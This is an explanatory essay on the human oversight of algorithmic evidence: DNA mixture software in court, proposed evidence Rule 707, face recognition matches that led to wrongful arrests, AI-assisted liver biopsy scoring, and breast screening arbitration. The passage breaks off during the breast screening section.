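The STRmix group borrow an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, but if one has been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%, we know whom to trust. The most useful point of agreement in the dispute is that both the group and Thompson wanted tests on samples whose contributors are known. Thompson specified that these samples should closely resemble those in real cases.

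Such tests can check likelihood ratios directly. If a program's ratios are correct, true contributors to a sample will get a ratio of 24 or more against their having contributed in at most one comparison out of 24, and a ratio of 1.2 million or more in at most one out of 1.2 million. A laboratory can easily make enough mixtures to check the first limit, but not the second.

*DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a validation study of STRmix in which 31 laboratories analysed 2,825 mixtures and the ratios were consistent across kits, instruments and mixture proportions. If those mixtures had three contributors each on average, they would allow about 8,500 comparisons with true contributors, enough to check ratios of up to a few thousand against a suspect having contributed. Large ratios in favour of a suspect having contributed are easier to check, because researchers can compare each mixture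 with thousands of people who did not contribute. TrueAllele's reported false-negative rate in the California case, one in 222 million, must come from the program's own model, since nobody could have observed errors that rare.

As with contested cases in other fields, good results over a whole collection are weak evidence of how a program performs on the hardest samples in it. To learn how a program performs on samples like the California one, a laboratory would need to test it on many known mixtures with contributions as small, degraded and unequal.

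*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a NIST review of the field, covers 20 published comparisons of different programs, problems with the validation data that laboratories have made public, testing on samples similar to those in casework, and what outsiders would need for an independent assessment. It also distinguishes reliability from relevance. Modern methods can produce a profile from a few skin cells, so even a correct ratio may not help much if the DNA arrived by indirect transfer or contamination. The STRmix group similarly doubted that anyone could infer much from whose DNA was on the California package, given how it had been stored and handled.

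### Courts and the source code

Courts in the United States have mostly admitted these results. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal judge in Michigan excluded a STRmix result in 2019, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. The defence can still challenge an admitted ratio at trial, but needs someone who can explain why a different setting might have produced a different number.

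Defendants have also asked to see the source code, which companies often treat as a trade secret. According to a Virginia court filing published by Cybergenetics, the state's crime laboratory neither has nor needs TrueAllele's code, because it tests the program itself. The filing also states that courts grant motions to block subpoenas for the code. But in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2021 that the defence could examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order.

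Code review and testing find different problems. An expert reading the code might find an error that affects only unusual samples and that ordinary validation would miss. But error-free code can still implement a poor model of drop-out, and only tests on known mixtures would show how much that matters. Open-source software makes code review much easier. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally gives ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of STRmix's. This agreement is reassuring about coding errors, although both programs could share a mistaken assumption.

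### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The rule covers a DNA analyst who testifies about a program's output, but it does not clearly cover output presented without an expert, for example through a witness who only ran the program.

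The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the text in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, a court would have to find that "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness meets the four requirements of Rule 702, if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempts "the output of basic scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment until February 2026.

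Many of the objections concerned scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right, since a rule that adds requirements is unlikely to make such evidence easier to introduce.

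*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes the response. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system. The committee preferred a redraft that ordinarily requires an expert but lets a court rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, "in exceptional circumstances". The redraft also requires advance notice to the other side.

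It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. This definition may still be too broad, because many ordinary statistical programs make predictions. Furman's example is a program that compares two works of art, as the Bradford software did with the de Brécy Tondo. It is less clear whether the definition covers STRmix, but this would seldom matter while analysts testify about its results.

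The draft note accompanying the rule may be more useful for DNA mixtures than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opposing side can access it, for example through a research licence. In the California case, a judge asking the first question would have wanted results from known mixtures with about as little DNA as the sample from the package.

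On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It wanted technology experts and others to examine the text first and help it decide whether the rule is needed at all. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee scheduled a symposium on the question for October 2026. Even if the committee goes ahead, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

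## Face recognition matches and the people who check them

Police often use face recognition to find a suspect, whereas a DNA laboratory usually compares a sample with a suspect they have already found. Software searches a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Somebody then decides whether any of them is the person sought. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results.

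### How a search produces a suspect

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two lists. A passport gate compares the traveller with the passport photograph. A search compares one picture with every picture in a database and returns a candidate list, which shows the most similar faces in order. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how the Australian Passport Office uses such searches to detect fraud. The office's software compares each new application photograph with all existing passport photographs, and staff check the candidate list for the applicant's face.

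As with the face comparison for the de Brécy Tondo, the score is not a probability. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used an algorithm that counts any score over 0.3 as a match. They rescaled the scores to make them easier to understand, moving the cut-off to 0.5. A pair that had scored 0.79 would then score 0.85, even though the evidence was the same.

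A search of a large face database is likely to turn up the wrong person with a convincing resemblance. Suppose a man looks so much like the person in a video that only one stranger in 100,000 would look as similar. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to ten people, including him, he would almost certainly be the culprit. But in a database of a million people, about ten strangers would look that similar. Even if the culprit is also in the database and looks equally similar, each of the eleven has only about a 9% chance of being the culprit.

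The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. Suppose half of all culprits are in the database, and the software ranks those culprits first 90% of the time. If it always returns a candidate, the first one will be the culprit in only 45% of searches, although the developer could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate.

Error rates can also look very small when they are calculated over every face scanned. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in a live trial in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. Those eight errors are 0.0009% of the faces but about 4% of the alerts. The 4% figure is the relevant one for an officer deciding how far to trust an alert.

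### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people choose from these lists. They searched a database of over a million Australian passport photographs and showed participants the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent. In the main comparison between groups, they had 18 seconds per list.

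Untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work did no better, at 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, but would never have caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong face less often, which matters more for avoiding wrongful arrests. Years in the job made no measurable difference within either group of staff.

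White and colleagues suggest that the software made the task harder because it could pick lookalikes from an enormous collection. A comparison they had not planned fits this explanation. Participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian faces (52.3% against 48.1%), for which the software had fewer close lookalikes to choose from, since about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian. However, other differences between the photographs could explain this result.

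Some features of the experiment probably made people less accurate than they would be in a careful investigation. They had little time, and the earlier photographs of adults were almost ten years old on average. But passport photographs are much clearer than most security footage. Selecting staff for ability may help more than experience does. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on the same kind of test.

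### Averaging an examiner with an algorithm

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) studied a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. They chose pairs that were hard for both people and software, and gave the professionals and super-recognisers three months to rate them from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). Four algorithms scored the same pairs. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

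| Group or algorithm | Accuracy (median for groups) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 face reviewers, trained for faster checks | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

Accuracy varied widely within each specialist group. Every group included someone who did worse than the median student and someone who made no errors. David White, one of the researchers, told UNSW (2018) that this variation is a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner.

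When Phillips and colleagues then averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's, median accuracy was 1.0, significantly better than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. The two middle algorithms improved an examiner's accuracy about as much as a second examiner did, and the 2015 algorithm did not help. NIST noted at the time that forensic casework did not combine examiners and software in this way.

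Algorithms have improved a lot since 2017. The one that Mueller and colleagues used got all 160 of their pairs right, while people in a pilot test averaged 64%. The pictures showed models and Polish media personalities, and were probably much better than a typical frame from a car park camera. But when an algorithm makes no errors on a set of pictures, averaging in a person's rating cannot improve its ranking and might make it worse. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence that combining independent ratings can help, but weaker evidence that adding an examiner to current software helps on clear photographs.

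### Checking a match after seeing the answer

The examiners in the 2018 study rated every pair without knowing the algorithms' scores, whereas people who check a match usually know what the software found. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much this knowledge matters with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded. Some volunteers saw 12 pairs of faces without labels. Others saw the same pairs labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that a computer or another person had made the decision. Each pair had the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

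When a pair of faces showed two different people but was labeled "same", volunteers judged them to be the same person 25% of the time, compared with 17% for the "different" label and 19% for no label. For pairs that did show one person, the figures were 72%, 66% and 70%, respectively. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before answering "same", but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human made no difference.

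On these figures, a "same" judgment from someone who has seen no label has a likelihood ratio of roughly 70/19, or about 3.7. After a "same" label, the ratio falls to 72/25, or about 2.9, so the check still provides some evidence, but less than it would without the label. Most of the false confirmations would have happened without the label too, because the volunteers found the faces similar. Professional examiners might be less suggestible, but the study did not test them.

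People also resist good advice. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people had help from an algorithm that was over 90% accurate. Most did better than they had alone, but on average they did far worse than the algorithm would have done alone, because they missed its errors and overturned many of its correct answers. In Mueller and colleagues' own experiments, participants knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but none matched its perfect score. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", without a similarity score, leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs of faces.

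More accurate software may also make each remaining error harder to catch. In a study that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Hurrying probably makes this worse, since people in a 2025 experiment relied more on automation when they had less time (*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*).

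In real searches, the same faces also tend to be difficult for both the software and the person checking it. Carragher and Hancock found that people's accuracy was correlated with a real algorithm's similarity scores. Howard's experiment could not include this effect because the volunteers got their labels at random. The software is most likely to make an error when the wrong candidate looks like the person sought, which is also when a person is least likely to catch it.

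### From an 85% match to 86 days in jail

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, discovered that it was stolen and told the police. According to Reason, investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

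An investigator who compares the footage with the candidate's photograph is repeating the software's comparison. Investigators next showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. A witness may remember things that the camera did not record, but the line-up still depended on the software, which had selected Richardson for his resemblance to the seller. As the ACLU argued in a lawsuit about another Jacksonville case, police then choose the other photographs for their similarity to the candidate, so the candidate may well be the person in the line-up who looks most like the culprit.

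Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick would then have a likelihood ratio of 7, enough to raise the 45% probability from the earlier example to 85%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability rises to 53%. A second witness does not solve the problem, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

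Reason magazine found no other investigative step. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and, after extradition, another 53 in Jacksonville. Neither the arrest nor the extradition added any evidence about who had sold the car. Checking the time cards would have tested the match against separate evidence of where he was. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

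The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was incorrect to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. That is hard to accept if the only other evidence was a line-up that resulted from the match. The sheriff had said in 2025, about the other case, that he would throw out an officer who offered a match alone as grounds for an arrest.

The ACLU's count of 15 cases cannot give an error rate. It includes only cases that became public, and nobody has published a reliable total of searches and arrests to compare it with.

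### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams's case led to stricter rules. In 2018 a security camera filmed a man at a Shinola watch shop, and software wrongly flagged Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match, according to Gander Newsroom (2024). Detroit police arrested him in 2020. The magistrate who approved the warrant should have checked the evidence independently, but Williams's lawyers claim that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. If so, the magistrate could not properly test the match. The police told WXYZ that officers were then following general policies on technology and identification.

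Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000, without admitting liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), adopts these rules:

- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so a search for a shoplifter would no longer qualify.
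- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any candidate before an investigator receives the name.
- A match cannot justify an arrest, even together with a line-up identification. Police need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
- They also need independent evidence before they can put the candidate in a photo line-up. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view it, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
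- A warrant application must include a report on the quality of the original picture, any changes to it, and how many other photographs of the candidate the database contains.

The last rule is useful because, if the database has five other photographs of a man and the search ranked only one of them highly, the match may depend on the lighting or angle of that picture.

The agreement also required an audit of arrests that followed face recognition searches back to 2017, and the court can enforce its terms for four years. Enforcement matters because written policies have failed elsewhere. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes how police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. He alleges that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his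 lawsuit go ahead and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This ruling concerns grounds for arrest, which are separate from the rules on what a jury may hear.

### Article 14 and the second person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the output. Awareness alone may not help much. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them.

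Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police may therefore be exempt, although their mistakes can put someone in jail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article takes effect for these systems on 2 December 2027.

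Article 14 does not make clear how independent the two people have to be. "Separately" suggests that each should reach a conclusion alone, but the article does not require either of them to work without seeing the software's answer. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. That person will normally have seen the software's answer before reaching a conclusion.

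Howard's figures can be used to estimate how often two checkers would both accept a wrong match. If each accepts 25% of wrong matches after seeing the label "same person", and their errors on each pair are otherwise independent, both would accept about 6%. Without the label, each accepts 19% and both accept under 4%. But some wrong matches are much more convincing than others. If half of them fool 45% of checkers and the other half fool 5%, the average is still 25%, but two checkers would both accept about 10%.

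Two examiners who have seen the software's answer are not fully independent of it or of each other. The Detroit rule has the same weakness, since the second examiner reviews a candidate the first has already chosen. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners decide without seeing the algorithm's answer and that a third party combine the results. For a candidate list, a supervisor could give the second examiner several faces in random order, without scores or the first examiner's choice, and sometimes include only people known to be innocent. The supervisor could then also measure how often each examiner picks the wrong person.

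But even a blind examiner would be comparing faces, and a close lookalike might fool anyone. Police arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after an officer had checked the facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that he appears to have compared it only with her driving licence and social media photographs. A second officer looking at the same photographs could easily have agreed with him. After she had spent months in jail, her lawyer asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

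## Liver biopsies scored by one pathologist with software

Pathologists who score a liver biopsy usually have no independent evidence like the bank records that could show where Angela Lipps had been, so their reference standard is the opinion of other pathologists. In 2025, regulators in Europe and the United States accepted software trained on pathologists' scores, after its developer had tested it against more of their scores.

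The biopsies come from trials of drugs for MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, formerly NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. A pathologist examines stained slices of liver and scores fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen cells ("ballooning") from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. The sum of the first three scores is the activity score. Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, including at least one point for each feature. Patients have a second biopsy later, and researchers check whether more of them improved on the drug than on a placebo, for example by one stage of fibrosis.

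### How far pathologists disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement on these scores with weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average gap between two readers' scores ÷ average gap expected by chance)

The gap expected by chance is the average difference there would be if each reader kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to slides at random. If the readers differ by 0.4 of a grade on average and the gap expected by chance is 0.8, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Unlike a simple percentage, it corrects for the agreement that arises because both readers put most slides in the same grade.

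The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) lists kappas from earlier studies, including Kleiner and colleagues (2005) and Davison and colleagues (2020):

| Feature | Two readers, Kleiner | Same reader twice, Kleiner | Two readers, Davison | Same reader twice, Davison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
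| Fat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Inflammation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Fibrosis | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Kleiner's figures for agreement between readers come from only 32 biopsies, and the agency considered Davison's study closer to a worst case. Even so, when scoring inflammation, Davison's pathologists agreed less with their own earlier scores than with each other's.

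A pathologist's inconsistency matters a lot when a trial's result depends on a change between two biopsies. In published data, pathologists who read a slide twice gave the same fibrosis stage 72% of the time. If half of the second readings that differed gave a lower stage, about 14% of patients whose livers had not changed would seem to have improved.

Suppose a drug improves fibrosis in 40% of patients, compared with 20% on placebo. If pathologists detect 75% of real improvements and record a false improvement in 15% of patients who did not improve, the trial will show improvement in about 39% of patients on the drug and 27% on placebo, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. The trial would then need about 240 patients per group, instead of 80, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, and a smaller trial could easily miss it.

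### What the software does

PathAI, a company in Boston, built the software as AIM-NASH and now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist. Neural networks first classify each pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat or a ballooned cell. According to the European Medicines Agency, PathAI trained them on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, though Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) gives the number of pathologists as 59. A second set of networks then turns the resulting map into the four scores. PathAI trained these on scores that ten liver pathologists had given to whole slides.

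The ten pathologists did not all score alike, so PathAI had the second-stage networks estimate each pathologist's bias during training. If one tended to score ballooning high, the model could attribute part of those high scores to that tendency rather than to the slides. The software leaves these biases out when it is in use, but it cannot identify a bias that all ten share.

The trial pathologist sees the slide, the four scores and an optional coloured overlay showing where the software found each feature. The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough and looks for signs of other diseases. If the pathologist's own score for a feature is within one point of the software's, the software's score stands. If the gap is two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

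PathAI intended this rule to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, but it leaves the pathologist very little control. Ballooning has only three grades, so the pathologist can reject the software's score only if one of them gives a 0 and the other a 2. A one-point difference can decide whether a patient enters a trial and whether the drug seems to have worked. The rule therefore makes sense only if the software is usually right when it differs from a pathologist by one point.

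### The validation study

PathAI tested the whole procedure on 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials, none of which it had used for training. Pairs of expert pathologists set the reference standard, and a third broke ties. Eight other pathologists scored slides without the software, at least three per case, and six scored them with it. PathAI aimed to show that the assisted readers' agreement with the reference standard, measured by kappa, was at most 0.1 lower than the unaided readers'.

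| Feature | Unaided pathologists vs panel | Assisted pathologists vs panel | Software alone vs panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The assisted readers met this target for all four features. They agreed with the panel clearly better than unaided readers did on inflammation and ballooning, but showed no real gain on fat or fibrosis.

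The last two columns are nearly the same because the pathologists rarely overruled the software. They differed from it by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in under 2%. This also explains why pathologists using the software agreed almost perfectly with each other, with kappas of at least 0.91 for every feature. Treating two of their readings as separate evidence would be correlation neglect, since both are mostly the software's score.

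The agency pointed out that the software and one pathologist are meant to replace a panel of three, so a single unaided pathologist is not the most relevant comparison. PathAI then compared the scores of pathologists using the software with the combined scores of several unaided pathologists. The assisted pathologists did slightly worse, but stayed within the margin of 0.1.

Assisted readers correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel put at fibrosis stage 2 or 3, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the other patients. A trial restricted to those stages would therefore enrol more eligible patients but also more ineligible ones. The agency thought it debatable whether this was due to chance or a systematic fault.

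The evidence that the software is more consistent than pathologists is much stronger. The software gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times. It gave the same score 93–96% of the time when technicians rescanned slides in the same laboratory, and 85–91% of the time when different laboratories scanned them. Pairs of unaided pathologists gave the same score only 45–70% of the time.

### What the regulators accepted

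The European Medicines Agency's committee adopted its opinion in February 2025. It can now accept evidence from the software as scientifically valid when it assesses new MASH drugs, as VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)* explains. Drug companies may use the software to help a single central pathologist choose patients and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The opinion sets several conditions:

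- The pathologist must review the output and accept or reject each score.
- Laboratories must scan the slides with one particular scanner, the Aperio AT2.
- The opinion covers only the current, "locked" version. A company that uses the software must document even minor changes when it applies to sell a drug, and major changes might require a new qualification.
- It does not cover use of the software to decide whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis as a trial's final endpoint.

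The agency also advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on whether they use the software's scores or the human scores for rejected slides. It recommended including pathologists from other regions in any later validation, because all the validation data came from the United States.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the software in December 2025, almost six years after first meeting with PathAI about it. The FDA (2025) makes a more modest claim about accuracy, that assisted readings matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. It says the software could save time and resources now spent on having several experts score each biopsy, but does not explicitly say that one assisted pathologist may replace a panel. It also makes pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation". If American trials use the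 two-point rule, a pathologist could be responsible for a score that differs from their own.

### When the reference standard is expert opinion

Agreement with a panel can be a misleading measure of accuracy, even if every member is competent. In an invented example, pathologists judge whether a slide shows ballooning. On 80% of slides, each pathologist is right 85% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each pathologist is right only 30% of the time on those. Errors are otherwise independent, and the reference standard is the majority vote of three pathologists.

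Now suppose that software learns to give whatever answer most pathologists would give. It will be right on all of the ordinary slides and wrong on all of the misleading ones:

| Scorer | Agrees with the panel | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Another pathologist | 77% | 74% |
| Software that gives the commonest answer | 91% | 80% |
| Perfect scorer | 79% | 100% |

The software is more accurate than one pathologist because it removes individual lapses. But it keeps the errors that pathologists share, and it would rank far above a scorer that was always right in a validation study.

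Nobody knows how often pathologists share errors about ballooning. In a separate test, three of them checked PathAI's overlays on small areas of tissue. Two found that the overlay marked ballooning adequately in about 95% of the areas where they saw it, while the third said 72%. PathAI found that the third pathologist had counted as ballooned a group of cells that the other two and the software had not. The overlay may well have been right, but agreement from two of three pathologists is weak evidence of that, particularly since the software had learned from pathologists too.

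In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem in decisions about child-abuse reports. They propose training software on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. They warn that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

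Panels also disagree with each other. In a 2021 study that the agency cites, two panels of three experts scored the same 100 biopsies, and the kappas between the panels were 0.46 for inflammation and 0.51 for ballooning. The software's kappas with a panel, 0.42 and 0.56, are for different slides, but they suggest it agrees with a panel on these features about as well as another panel would. This is a good reason to think the software could do a panel's job, but not to think that the scores from either are correct.

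### Dawid–Skene and keeping the disagreement

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the true answers:

1. Start with a rough probability for each possible answer on each slide, such as the share of raters who gave it.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how common each true grade is and how often each rater gives each score when a given grade is true.
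3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probabilities for each slide. The probability of a grade is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the chance that each rater would give the score they gave if that grade were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method can go against the majority. Suppose it estimates that one pathologist is right about ballooning 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whether or not ballooning is present. Starting from even odds, if the first says yes and the others say no, the odds that it is present are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. PathAI's correction for bias is similar, but it estimates how far each pathologist's scores are shifted rather than a full table of their errors.

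The basic method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true grade is known. If two pathologists learned the same mistaken definition of ballooning, their agreement will tend to raise their estimated accuracy and lower that of a third who disagrees. More slides won't fix this, because the two will repeat the same mistake on them.

A developer can instead train the software on the full spread of pathologists' scores. If ten pathologists score a slide and one gives 0, five give 1 and four give 2, the software learns to predict 10%, 50% and 40% for those scores rather than only a score of 1. A trial could then send slides with a wide predicted spread to a panel and let one pathologist handle the rest. Researchers can also have new pathologists score the slides to check whether the percentages are calibrated.

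This seems better than hiding the disagreement, but it requires many readings of each slide, and the percentages describe pathologists' opinions. If all ten pathologists make the same mistake, the software will predict the wrong grade with 100% confidence.

### Evidence beyond the pathologists

PathAI also used the software, without pathologists, to rescore completed trials. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant with the software's scores but not with the original reading. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the software's activity scores fell by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% for the central pathologist's scores. If a drug works, less noisy scoring should on average show a larger effect, so these mixed results are weak evidence about accuracy. A larger difference could also be due to chance,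 or to a change in the tissue that doesn't help patients.

Later outcomes would be a better check. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the software agreed perfectly with itself (a kappa of 1) but less well with expert consensus (0.62–0.74). It also reports that finer-grained versions of the software's scores predicted progression-free survival (how long patients lived without their disease getting worse) among patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis. This is good evidence that the scores capture something real about the disease. But pathologists' scores may predict survival just as well, so this result does not show which to believe when the software and a pathologist differ.

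Researchers could test whether the software or a panel is more accurate when they disagree by looking at patients whom the software put at stage 3 and the panel at stage 2. Their rate of cirrhosis could be compared with the rates among patients on whom both agreed. If 5% of those whom both put at stage 2 later developed cirrhosis, and 15% of those whom both put at stage 3 did, a rate of 13% in the disputed group would favour the software and 7% would favour the panel. This would require stored slides, years of follow-up, and enough disputed cases to tell such rates apart.

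Judging scores by patients' outcomes might not work for every feature. In a 2015 study that the European Medicines Agency cites, Angulo and colleagues found that fibrosis was the only feature of the biopsy associated with long-term outcomes. The software's clearest gains in agreement were on inflammation and ballooning, where outcomes may be little help in deciding whose scores were right.

Blood tests and scans could provide evidence sooner. Pink Sheet's *NASH Drug Development Experts Argue The Case For Noninvasive Tests* reports that clinical experts at an FDA meeting wanted large trials to include panels of these tests, to show whether they can predict how patients fare. A test that predicts this could help check both pathologists and software, because its errors would not come from reading the same slide. Breast screening researchers already have such outside evidence, because a biopsy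 or later follow-up can show whether a woman had cancer.

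## Breast screening when radiologists and AI disagree

In the UK, two specialists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a panel. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) report that double reading raises cancer detection by 6–15%, but that a shortage of readers makes it hard to sustain. The two readings are not always independent, because at the sites they studied the second reader could look at the first reader's opinion.

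### What contested mammograms are like

Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston reviewed two years of arbitration at a screening unit in Northern Ireland, in an audit published in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Readers had disagreed about 815 women. The unit recalled 312 of them (38%) and found 40 cancers, about 5% of the contested cases. That figure is a minimum, because the 503 women who were not recalled had no further tests at the time. Screening in Plymouth found cancer in 9.61 of every 1,000 women invited at ages 50 to 70, according to another abstract, so a contested case was about five times as likely as an ordinary one to be cancer.

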